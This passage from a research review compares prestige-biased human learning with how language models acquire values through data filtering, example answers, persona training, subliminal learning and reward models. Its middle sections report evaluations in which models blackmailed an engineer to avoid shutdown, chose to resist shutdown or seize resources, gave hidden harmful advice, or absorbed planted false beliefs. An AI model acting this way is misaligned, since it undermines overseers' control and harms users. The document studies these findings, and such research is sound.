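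The survey can't establish that the displays caused the belief, because participants were questioned only once, as adults, and had to rely on memory. Someone who has left the Church may remember their parents as less devout, or be less willing to call them "good Catholic role models", which was one of the items. Parents who went to Mass probably also took their children, taught them prayers and chose friends who did the same, and any of these could have influenced the children's belief. Leaving the Church could also explain the link with abuse, because people who have already left may be readier to believe the worst of priests. Some of the differences in the table also follow from how the researchers defined the groups, since people who say they reject the Church's teaching will score lower on a list of its doctrines.

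Experiments can test for causation, and Turpin and Willard cite one in which people were more willing to accept surprising scientific information after seeing someone act as though it were true. That supports the general theory, but accepting a surprising fact is very different from adopting a religion. Parents are also an imperfect test of prestige, because a child depends on and lives with them whether or not anyone admires them.

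The results for morality are weaker than those for belief. Turpin and Willard asked whether people agreed with the Church on matters such as abortion, divorce, contraception and sex before marriage. Even the Catholics who accepted Church teaching scored much lower on these questions than on doctrine. Those in this group who remembered more displays agreed with the Church more (0.30 standard deviations for each standard deviation of displays, 95% interval 0.08 to 0.52). Among ex-Catholics there was no clear association. Among Catholics who rejected Church teaching, the estimate was negative, but its interval included zero (−0.17, interval −0.42 to 0.07).

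Turpin and Willard suggest that people from devout homes may have felt more betrayed when the Church broke its own rules, and turned against its moral teaching as a result. Some of them may still have been acting on values they learned from their parents. The questions about parents included how far they had avoided harming others because of their religion. Someone who learned that standard at home could have rejected the bishops' views on contraception and divorce because the Church had protected men who harmed children. The survey would have counted this person as rejecting Catholic morality.

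## Training text, demonstrations and written characters as sources of an AI system's values

The people in these studies could watch a parent, a solar organiser or a respected neighbour and decide for themselves whether to follow. A language model learns from text that developers have gathered, from example answers, and from descriptions of the character they want it to have. Five questions drawn from the human case help show whether any of these sources influences a model the way an admired person influences people.

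Several questions help show whether part of an AI system's training plays the role that prestige plays in human learning. Does it decide whose conduct gets more weight, and does it rely on other people's regard to do so? If not, it is closer to success bias, or to something with no human counterpart. Does the learner copy traits in bundles, so that it can acquire values along with skills? Do those traits last and guide conduct in new situations? Does the learner choose its own teachers? The information-goods theory explains why natural selection favoured people who chose good teachers, so it doesn't explain a process in which someone else chooses them.

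### How developers choose and weight text

The web holds far more text than developers want to use, so they filter it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common method. Developers pick a reference set of text they consider good and train a small program, called a classifier, to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores every page by how closely it resembles the reference set, and the developers keep the highest-scoring fraction.

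Forum votes shaped some of the early reference sets and still have an indirect influence. The reference set for *The Pile* (2021), a large public dataset, was a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. *DataComp-LM* (2024) took part of its reference set from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. It paired each question with its highest-voted answer and used the pair only if the answer had a score of at least five. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), filtering with the classifier trained on this set and removing duplicates left 2.1% of the original text. *GneissWeb* (2025) reused the classifier alongside a new one, trained partly on pages that a language model rated as educational.

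Readers' approval therefore helps to decide what a language model learns from, but only indirectly. People voted for answers rather than for their writers, and the classifier rates a page by how closely its words resemble those of upvoted answers. It is as if a novice asked the camp who hunts best, noted how that man dressed, and then followed anyone dressed like him. Such resemblance can be a very poor guide to quality. In tests for *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), many pages that a classifier of this kind rated 100% likely to be good were nonsense, and many that it rated 0% were well written and informative.

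Some newer filters select for educational value. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring pages from 0 to 5 for how well they would suit schoolchildren, then keeping the top 50% and later the top 35%. Other developers also repeat the better text. For *Olmo 3* (2025), developers discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of text on each topic and repeated the best text up to seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twenty tiers of quality.

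To see what such weights can do, suppose 1,000 pages discuss whether a seller should tell a buyer about a hidden flaw, and better-scored pages more often favour telling. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the developers repeat the top 5% seven times, use the middle once and drop the rest.

| Quality score | Pages | Pages that favour telling | Times used | Pages in training | Of these, favour telling |
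|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 50 | 40 | 7 | 350 | 280 |
| Middle 55% | 550 | 275 | 1 | 550 | 275 |
| Bottom 40% | 400 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 435 | | 900 | 555 |

On the open web, 43.5% of the pages favour telling the buyer, compared with about 62% in the training text. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes two ways a language model might handle conflicting text. It might give each answer about as often as it appeared, which would make it moderately more honest. Or it might always give the most frequent answer, and then the weights would switch it from keeping quiet to telling. In both cases, the preference for clear writing would make the model more honest, although the developers in the example never considered honesty.

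A model's answers depend on more than how often each answer appears in its training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes experiments in which each mathematical problem appeared once with a correct answer and once with a random error. A language model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct answer 59% of the time, although smaller ones did no better than chance. Correct answers follow a rule that a network can learn, unlike random errors. Kind values may not have the same advantage over cruel ones, because a cruel code of conduct can be just as consistent.

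Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested directly whether changing the mix of training text changes a model's conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they trained several language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version was also trained on invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave the models dilemmas with two possible actions. The bad action might, for example, help an AI system avoid being shut down or gain resources at people's expense. The version trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with the added documents. On dilemmas for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

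After both versions had gone through the same further training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. The effect lasted and extended to new cases, although choosing between two written options is closer to stating an intention than to an act that requires giving something up. The added text had an effect because it dealt directly with how AI systems behave, and this didn't depend on anyone's admiration. Documents about AI systems behaving badly had a much weaker effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matched dilemmas and didn't raise it on the others.

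### Example answers

Developers can also show a language model the behaviour they want. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of doing this with the company's language model, Claude, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests were fictional scenarios in which an AI system has a goal and could achieve it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI system faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

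In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the AI system gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of refusals with reasons.

This resembles the difference between an apprentice who is honest only in the workshop and one who is also honest elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained that way. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence that reasons made the difference.

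Human learners seem to need actions more than explanations, because actions such as the solar organisers' own installations help them judge sincerity. Training adjusts a language model towards an example whether or not anyone meant it, so an explanation may teach the model more than an act, because it covers more situations.

How much an example answer counts in training does not depend on anyone's standing. Developers choose which answers to include, often with help from another language model. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting answers with a reward model, but this worked even less well than keeping the refusals.

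### Characters in text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that a language model learns to imitate many characters as it learns to predict text, because people's beliefs and aims help to predict what they will write. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, in whose voice the model answers users. Each example answer in that training is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, so learning to give good advice could also make the model less likely to commit blackmail.

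This account predicts that a language model trained to show one trait will also pick up related ones. Models that learned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. This broader malice didn't appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Unlike the girl who copied the hunter's charcoal and carrots, a language model seems to pick up extra traits because they tend to accompany the trained trait in the people and characters it has read about.

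If so, developers could describe the character they want and expect much of its conduct to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is such a description, and it favours giving Claude certain human-like qualities. *Open Character Training*, by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), tested the approach on three small language models. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. A larger language model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained the small models to prefer those answers to their own. They then had the small models write about themselves and converse with themselves, and trained them on the resulting text.

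Maiya and colleagues had each language model silently choose one of two traits to display, many thousands of times, and asked another language model to identify the choice. Before training, the three small language models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. Afterwards it was 0.87, so training on a shared description had removed much of the difference between them. The language model that identified the traits had also played the characters, which may have made its own manner easier for it to recognise. The characters included a loving assistant and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The same method could produce either, whereas a person learning from someone they admire would have had some reason to prefer the loving one.

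Whether such a character lasts may depend on when the language model is trained on it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents in a training set, each assessing the document against a written constitution. Language models trained on these comments from the start later prioritized truthfulness and justice in unfamiliar dilemmas. Models trained on them only near the end of pretraining prioritized learning and creativity, as did models never trained on them. All had the same training afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of internal activity linked to character traits form early and survive later training, which may explain the difference.

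Other results suggest that late training can be enough. Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement from documents they added only in the last 10% of pretraining. After pretraining, Kutasov and colleagues added documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AI systems, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents survived further training with rewards. These documents often showed AI systems making decisions, while Minder and colleagues' comments were mostly about ordinary web pages. Perhaps late text can teach an AI system how to act in a certain kind of situation but can't easily reorder its priorities. Testing this would require trying both kinds of text early and late in training.

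Kutasov and colleagues also found that their language models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. A language model can evidently learn to describe a character's views without fully adopting them, as an apprentice can learn to recite his master's principles.

A language model can also pick up preferences from human characters. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers wrote 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with spreadsheets or offers emotional support. The helper always gives good advice and never mentions liking or disliking the work, but the narration hints at it through body language. A model trained on stories whose helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets later chose a spreadsheet task over emotional support 66% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 16% after stories whose helpers seemed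 to dislike spreadsheets. The preference also extended to logic puzzles, which weren't in the stories.

This is much closer to taking on someone's preferences than copying a phrase would be, because the language model made a kind of choice that the characters never made. But it gave up nothing by choosing, and liking spreadsheets isn't a standard of conduct. Another experiment came closer to testing conduct by training a language model on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helper secretly gave harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones.

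### Teachers and students

Developers often train one language model on the outputs of another, so they must choose a teacher. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write their advice conversations because it was capable and less prone than Claude Opus 4 to the misconduct they wanted to prevent. The developers, not the student model, chose the teacher, and they judged its conduct for themselves, which is success bias.

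A language model trained on another model's outputs can acquire traits that those outputs never mention, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that refers to cats, then train a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is, it often names cats more frequently than it did before the training.

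According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models often become more likely to express either the teacher's trait or a related one. This resembles copying several traits together, but the effect depends on how the teacher is related to the student, not on the teacher's standing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same language model. A novice can learn from an admired hunter of another people, but in these experiments a mediocre teacher that shares the student's original model would probably teach more than an excellent one that doesn't.

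Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that reduces the computing power needed by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network. The effect also appears reliably when researchers train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through its own service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose which method that service uses.

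It's also unclear what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier tests can't separate a preference from the concept it concerns. A student that names the owl as its favourite animal may have acquired its teacher's liking for owls, or it may just be more likely to mention owls. Using a teacher that hates owls could distinguish the two. If its students also called the owl their favourite animal, they would have picked up the topic and not the attitude.

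### Who does the choosing

All these methods can determine whose conduct gets more weight, and several pass on traits that last or come in bundles. In most of them, though, the learner doesn't choose whom to learn from. A novice who thinks badly of a hunter can follow someone else, but a language model can't refuse a document, and it doesn't have to win anyone's favour to read one. Developers pick the reference sets, write the characters and appoint the teachers, so if prestige matters in AI training, it may matter mainly through what developers themselves respect.

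A language model can help select training text. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers had language models write training examples and kept those that fitted what the models already seemed to know. Training on these examples made the models more accurate than training on examples drawn from reliable documents. The researchers still chose the criterion for selection.

Training could teach a language model to learn more from some sources than from others, even when it is trained on all of them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented names for famous people. They first trained a language model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two meaningless strings. Statements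 that began with one string always matched the answers, and statements that began with the other never did.

The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, using the same two strings but no questions or answers. When they tested it on the new names, it had learned more from statements that began with the reliable string. The second round of training didn't reward this, so the first round must have changed how the model learned. The effect was small, but it became noticeable in language models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

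In a related experiment, each string correctly indicated whether a statement was true or false only 95% of the time. The language model learned more from false statements with the reliable string than from true statements with the unreliable one. A string's overall record outweighed the truth of particular statements, much as people may overlook a bad month from a hunter with a good reputation.

On one test, however, which asked directly whom each name stood for, the language model did better with a third string it had never seen than with the reliable one. It may have learned to discount an unreliable source without learning to trust a reliable one. When the researchers combined the two rounds of training, the model did better with the reliable string than with the new one.

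Even without that puzzle, this would be closer to success bias than to prestige bias, because the language model could compare each source's statements with the answers but had no examples of anyone citing, praising or deferring to either source.

Experiments with real web text give little sign that a source's standing matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested the effect of putting information about each page in front of its text. With web addresses, a language model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Quality scores made no noticeable difference, though they should have helped too if the labels worked by showing which pages to trust. Addresses probably help because they show what subject and style to expect. Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*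 (2025) found that they made language models worse at using a short passage to work out what kind of text it came from.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that language models learn to trust prestigious sources. Researchers trained language models on thousands of invented documents that supported a false claim. In different versions, the documents cited famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. The models believed the claim about equally in every case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. Belief depended more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

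Every document in that experiment supported the same claim, and a reader who hears only one side has little reason to weigh its sources. *Story Imprinting* tests what happens when sources conflict. The researchers wrote 7,216 stories about helpers and only then added the name of a university, in details such as a branded cup. When someone said they were confused, helpers linked to elite universities such as Harvard mentioned one animal, and those linked to less selective universities mentioned another. The researchers also swapped the animals so that neither had an advantage. After training, GPT-4.1 mentioned the elite helpers' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' animal in 21.7%.

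Another set of stories shifted GPT-4.1's moral views. Some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today. After training on stories in which characters from elite universities defended future generations, the model sided with future generations in 54.8% of its answers to open questions. The figure was 21.1% when those characters defended people alive today, and 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random. When it had to choose between charities, it chose the future-focused one 71.8%, 44.8% and 69.2% of the time, respectively, up from 16.3% before training. The arguments, or the training itself, therefore moved its choice of charity much more than the universities did.

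The researchers doubt that prestige explains the difference, partly because of the results in *Believe It or Not*. In their other experiments, the Assistant mostly took on the habits of characters who resembled it. It picked up a helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and a dismissive character's about 10%. When they told it to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's quirk. They suggest that the language model represents the Assistant as someone similar to a graduate of an elite university. They haven't ruled prestige out, and they mention preliminary signs that social status can affect whose habits the Assistant takes on.

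Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the trained language model to answer as a helper from one of the less selective universities. It should switch to those helpers' animal if similarity matters, but keep favouring the elite helpers' animal if prestige does. To test the effect of regard rather than a famous name, researchers could leave universities out of the stories and show bystanders seeking out one of two equally competent helpers while ignoring the other, as in the experiments with children.

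## Human raters and reward models as sources of an AI system's values

Ratings bring people's approval into training more directly than text selection does, because developers train the language model to give answers that a reward model predicts raters will prefer. A rater therefore seems a better candidate for the role of the admired person than a web page or an example answer.

### How comparisons become a reward

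A rater says only which of two answers is better, but training needs a number for each answer. Most developers get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. As Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets it out, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

chance of preferring A = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

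Here exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, the chance is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 7.4), or 73%. Rewards of 103 and 102 would give the same answer, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the raters' choices. Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B. If the next rater picks A, training widens the gap slightly. If the rater picks B, training narrows the gap by 2.7 times as much, because the prediction was further off. These changes cancel out on average when raters pick A 73% of the time.

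The formula does not include who made each comparison, so a rater's reputation among the other raters has no effect on the rewards. A respected philosopher's comparison counts as much as an inattentive student's. To give some people more influence, developers have to recruit more people like them or count their comparisons more than once.

### Raters, instructions and tallies

The people who write the rating instructions also shape what a reward model learns. According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), developers write guidelines on aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and crowdworkers interpret them. A rater who likes blunt answers may still mark one down because the guidelines ask for tact, and the reward model then learns the guideline writer's standard.

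People don't always reward what they think they value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Their stated priorities did little to predict which concrete features their ratings rewarded. Their written comments were better predictors. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight. The participants stated their own priorities, so raters who follow someone else's guidelines might behave differently.

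It is less clear how much the choice of raters matters. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged which of two actions was preferable in a series of scenarios, and their leanings were similar across the recorded demographic groups. Most lived in the United States or Britain, so the study can't show whether raters elsewhere would agree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes experiments in which the results of training changed with the raters, the rating scale and the way of combining disagreements.

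The way a developer combines raters' votes affects how much more reward the preferred answer gets. Suppose that five of ten raters prefer a frank answer, three prefer a tactful one and two are neutral. If the developer splits each neutral vote between the two answers, the frank answer has 60% support and a reward lead of 0.41. If the developer drops the neutral votes, its support rises to 62.5% and its lead to 0.51. If the developer records only the majority's verdict, the data leave out the three votes for tact, and the formula alone puts no limit on the lead.

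### The network beneath the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. They change it to produce a score instead of the next word, then train it on comparisons. What it learned from the text may therefore affect its scores.

In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 entries for reward models built on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored forms of "freedom" highest.

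Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this difference was general. They put 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, to ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They classified the answers using a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

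The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. If two bell-shaped distributions are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The contrast was larger among the ten highest-scoring words, where the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

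These reward models differed in size and training as well as in base model, so the researchers trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed until about a third of the way through training. The researchers then tried between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but the number did, and it took roughly 100,000 to close most of the gap.

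That figure may not apply elsewhere. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's language model, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close its gap with either of the others. Two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed strikingly from each other. That team's method was designed to preserve the original network's language abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

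The language models showed the same split between agency and communion before they were turned into reward models. It appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma versions that the researchers compared on "freedom" and "love", and it tended to be larger in larger models. But single words are weak evidence of values, and scoring "freedom" above "love" does little to show that a model would advise someone to leave a marriage.

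Pretraining can also act a second time, through the language model that developers train with the reward. Christian and colleagues give the rule that this training approximates:

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the language model's existing habits. The table applies the rule to a choice between two answers, one frank and one tactful, where the frank answer's reward is higher by 1.

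| Chance of the frank answer before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |

If the language model starts out equally likely to give the frank or the tactful answer, and β is 1, it ends up giving the frank answer as often as raters prefer it. With stronger training, it gives the frank answer almost every time, even if only 73% of raters prefer it. With weaker training, a model that was rarely frank at the start stays tactful most of the time, even though most raters wanted frankness.

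### Which opinions and styles score well

Elle studied whose opinions reward models favour. She used seven reward models to score each possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of people in 60 demographic groups. The models' percentages were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

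The seven reward models ranked the groups in a broadly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was only 0.42 among the education groups, so the result about schooling is less certain. How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The match with all respondents on PRISM ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Elle also tried prompting the reward models to take a particular group's point of view and found no evidence that this removed their biases.

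If reward models had learned to defer to educated people, we would expect the opposite result. But a match between opinions doesn't show where the reward model's opinions came from. The raters may not have included any Southerners, and the match could come from the pretraining text or from the way reward models score short survey replies.

Some reward model scores probably reflect nobody's opinion. In the 2025 word search, Christian and colleagues found that references to groups such as Jews, Black people and homosexuals received low scores. They suspect that this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. Raters mark down hateful answers, which often mention these groups, so a reward model can learn to penalise the mention itself. If they are right, raters who objected to hatred helped produce a system that treats references to its victims as bad.

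Preferences about style are easier to trace. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest much the same. They might pad an answer about exercise, break it into a numbered list, or replace "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

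The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across the five features tested, which included vagueness and agreement with the user, they disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with people most often over jargon and vagueness, in more than half of cases, and least often over structure, in about 15%, because people liked lists too.

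The ratings were part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, raters picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. These preferences were modest, but the reward models magnified them. On the rewritten answers, the five features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with the reward models' choices (0.36). A reward model that can't separate the effect of a list from the effect of the content may reward both, much as the girl copied the hunter's charcoal along with his useful habits. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version lost reduced the rate of conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%.

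Raters' tastes also vary with the setting. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that votes in three datasets favoured wordier answers and more structured formatting. Votes also favoured politer answers in two of the datasets, but politeness made almost no difference in the third, which came from a public website where people compare chatbots.

### Admired person, authority or audience

A novice who wonders whether a hunter is really generous can see whether he shares his meat. AI training provides no such evidence about raters, because the reward model learns only from their choices. A rater who rewards honest answers but lies outside work would teach it the same thing as an honest rater who made the same choices.

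*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) puts this distinction in mathematical form by treating the answers people give and the answers they prefer as separate quantities. A person who would snap back at an insult may still prefer to read the patient reply. Ratings record the preference, so training on them can make a language model more patient than any of its raters. But ratings lack the protection that credibility-enhancing displays give human learners, because raters can approve of a sacrifice without making one themselves.

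Training also differs from prestige-biased learning in that the learner doesn't choose whom to learn from. A language model earns its scores from a judge that somebody else chose, and it can't leave a rater with poor judgement any more than it can refuse a training document.

That sounds more like a child under a parent's authority, but people also treat praise and punishment as information, not merely as things to seek or avoid. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. If Allen only wanted the praise, he would stop writing that way once the mentor stopped reading his work. He continues because he learned from the praise what good writing is and has come to find such sentences satisfying. *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that costs the wrongdoer nothing, but sends a message,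 to work as well as one that hurts.

People also give rewards as if the learner will interpret them this way. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had participants train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house. Participants tended to reward each correct step. A dog that interprets the reward as "this is the right way" soon reaches the house, but one that maximizes its rewards learns to walk back and forth along the path, collecting a reward each time it goes forward. To stop this, a trainer has to reward only arrival or punish backtracking heavily enough, but participants strongly tended to keep rewarding the steps.

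Training with a reward model combines the two kinds of learning. The reward model uses comparisons as evidence of what people want, much as Allen uses his mentor's praise. The training program then moves the language model towards whatever scores highest, as with the dog that never goes indoors. If the reward model rewards length as if it were quality, the language model will become wordy, even if every rater would have objected to the result.

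One test for the carpenter's apprentice, whether he stays honest after his master has gone, is also less informative for a language model. Allen has to keep choosing clear sentences, but a model keeps its habits after the last rating because developers have stopped changing its weights. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that the model has acquired a value. Its conduct in situations unlike any the raters judged is better evidence.

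In some respects, a rater is most like an audience member. A comedian keeps the jokes that get laughs without admiring the crowd or knowing how anyone in it lives, and the crowd's taste easily changes the comedian's delivery but not their convictions. The evidence on length and lists fits this comparison well. The comparison fails in one way, because a comedian, unlike an AI system in training, starts with convictions and a career and can look for a different crowd.

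### What ratings can teach

The best argument for comparing raters to admired people also comes from Ho and colleagues. They imagine a child who notices that the healthiest and most successful adults she knows enjoy avocados, and comes to enjoy them too. Her existing tastes give her no reason to change, but natural selection could favour children who adopt the tastes of people who are doing well, because those tastes carry information that a child couldn't easily gather alone. This gives a learner a reason to let someone else alter its goals, a reason that Omohundro's book-loving agent lacked.

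Ratings could carry the same kind of information. A network that learns to predict web text has to predict both cruel and kind replies, and the text doesn't mark which ones people would want from an assistant, but a rater's comparison of two replies does. If developers asked experienced doctors to rate medical answers, the doctors' standing would help decide whose preferences counted, although the developers, not the network, would be deferring to it.

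However, pretraining may already supply many of an AI system's values. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four language models with no training beyond pretraining label moral claims as true or false, for example that it is polite to quit a job without notice. An algorithm searched for the set of labels that fitted together best according to the model, without using any human labels. These labels agreed with people's judgements at least 81% of the time on one collection of everyday cases. Models trained on them did about as well as models trained on human labels, or slightly better. The method was weakest at comparing how pleasant two outcomes were, where two of the smaller models reached only 60%.

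So ratings may not add the standards that most people share. Raters are more useful where the training text contains conflicting views, or where it offers little guidance because the question concerns an AI system's own role, such as when it should refuse a request. Ratings might still change which of its standards a system acts on, since a system can recognise that an act is wrong and do it anyway.

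Human raters and reward models seem to change a model's values fairly little in practice. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that language models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers changed these positions quickly. One set of examples made a small Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to stay neutral on immigration, while another made it 15 points more likely to be supportive. Later training on two popular sets of comparisons between answers mostly left the positions unchanged. The researchers call the changes minimal, but on climate change, support rose by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another. Those two figures come from a dataset in which AI systems did the rating, so they are weak evidence about human raters.

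Two other studies suggest that the earlier stages of training matter more. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues examined how language models balance truth against kindness, for instance when someone asks about a cake that deserves one star out of five. They trained eight models, one for each combination of two starting networks, two sets of comparisons and two training methods. The starting network had a more lasting effect on the balance than the comparisons or the training method. In 2026 a team at Google DeepMind compared the released versions of two Gemini models with versions that had received only pretraining and training on example answers, and found them very similar on a range of safety tests. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models.

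Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect in their own experiments largely to the pairs of answers that raters see. The preferred and rejected answers usually took much the same position and differed in length, tone or style, so a rater could not express a view on immigration by choosing between them. The researchers then had a language model write new pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer for a position and one against it. The results depended on the training method. One method, which keeps the model being trained close to its starting point, still changed almost nothing. Another strongly reinforced a position the model already leaned towards, but moved it only part of the way to the opposite one. No rater took part in this experiment, because the researchers chose in advance which position to mark as preferred.

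## Whether trained language models defer to high-status sources

A trained language model may give more weight to some people's claims than to others'. People often write about students consulting professors and patients taking a doctor's advice, so a model trained on their writing could learn to defer to such sources without any developer intending it. Researchers can test for this by adding a claim to a question and changing only who makes the claim. Three studies from 2026 did this with wrong answers, and the source made a large difference in most of the models they tested.

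### Endorsers of different rank

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared once by itself and eight times with an added line in which one of four people endorsed the right answer or a wrong one. For medical questions, the four were a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, and only the endorser's title and the endorsed answer changed.

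The models tended to favour the endorsed answer more when the endorser's rank was higher. The table shows the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on one set of medical exam questions. With no endorsement, it got 54.3% right.

| Endorser | Accuracy when endorsing the right answer | Accuracy when endorsing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
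| Chief resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

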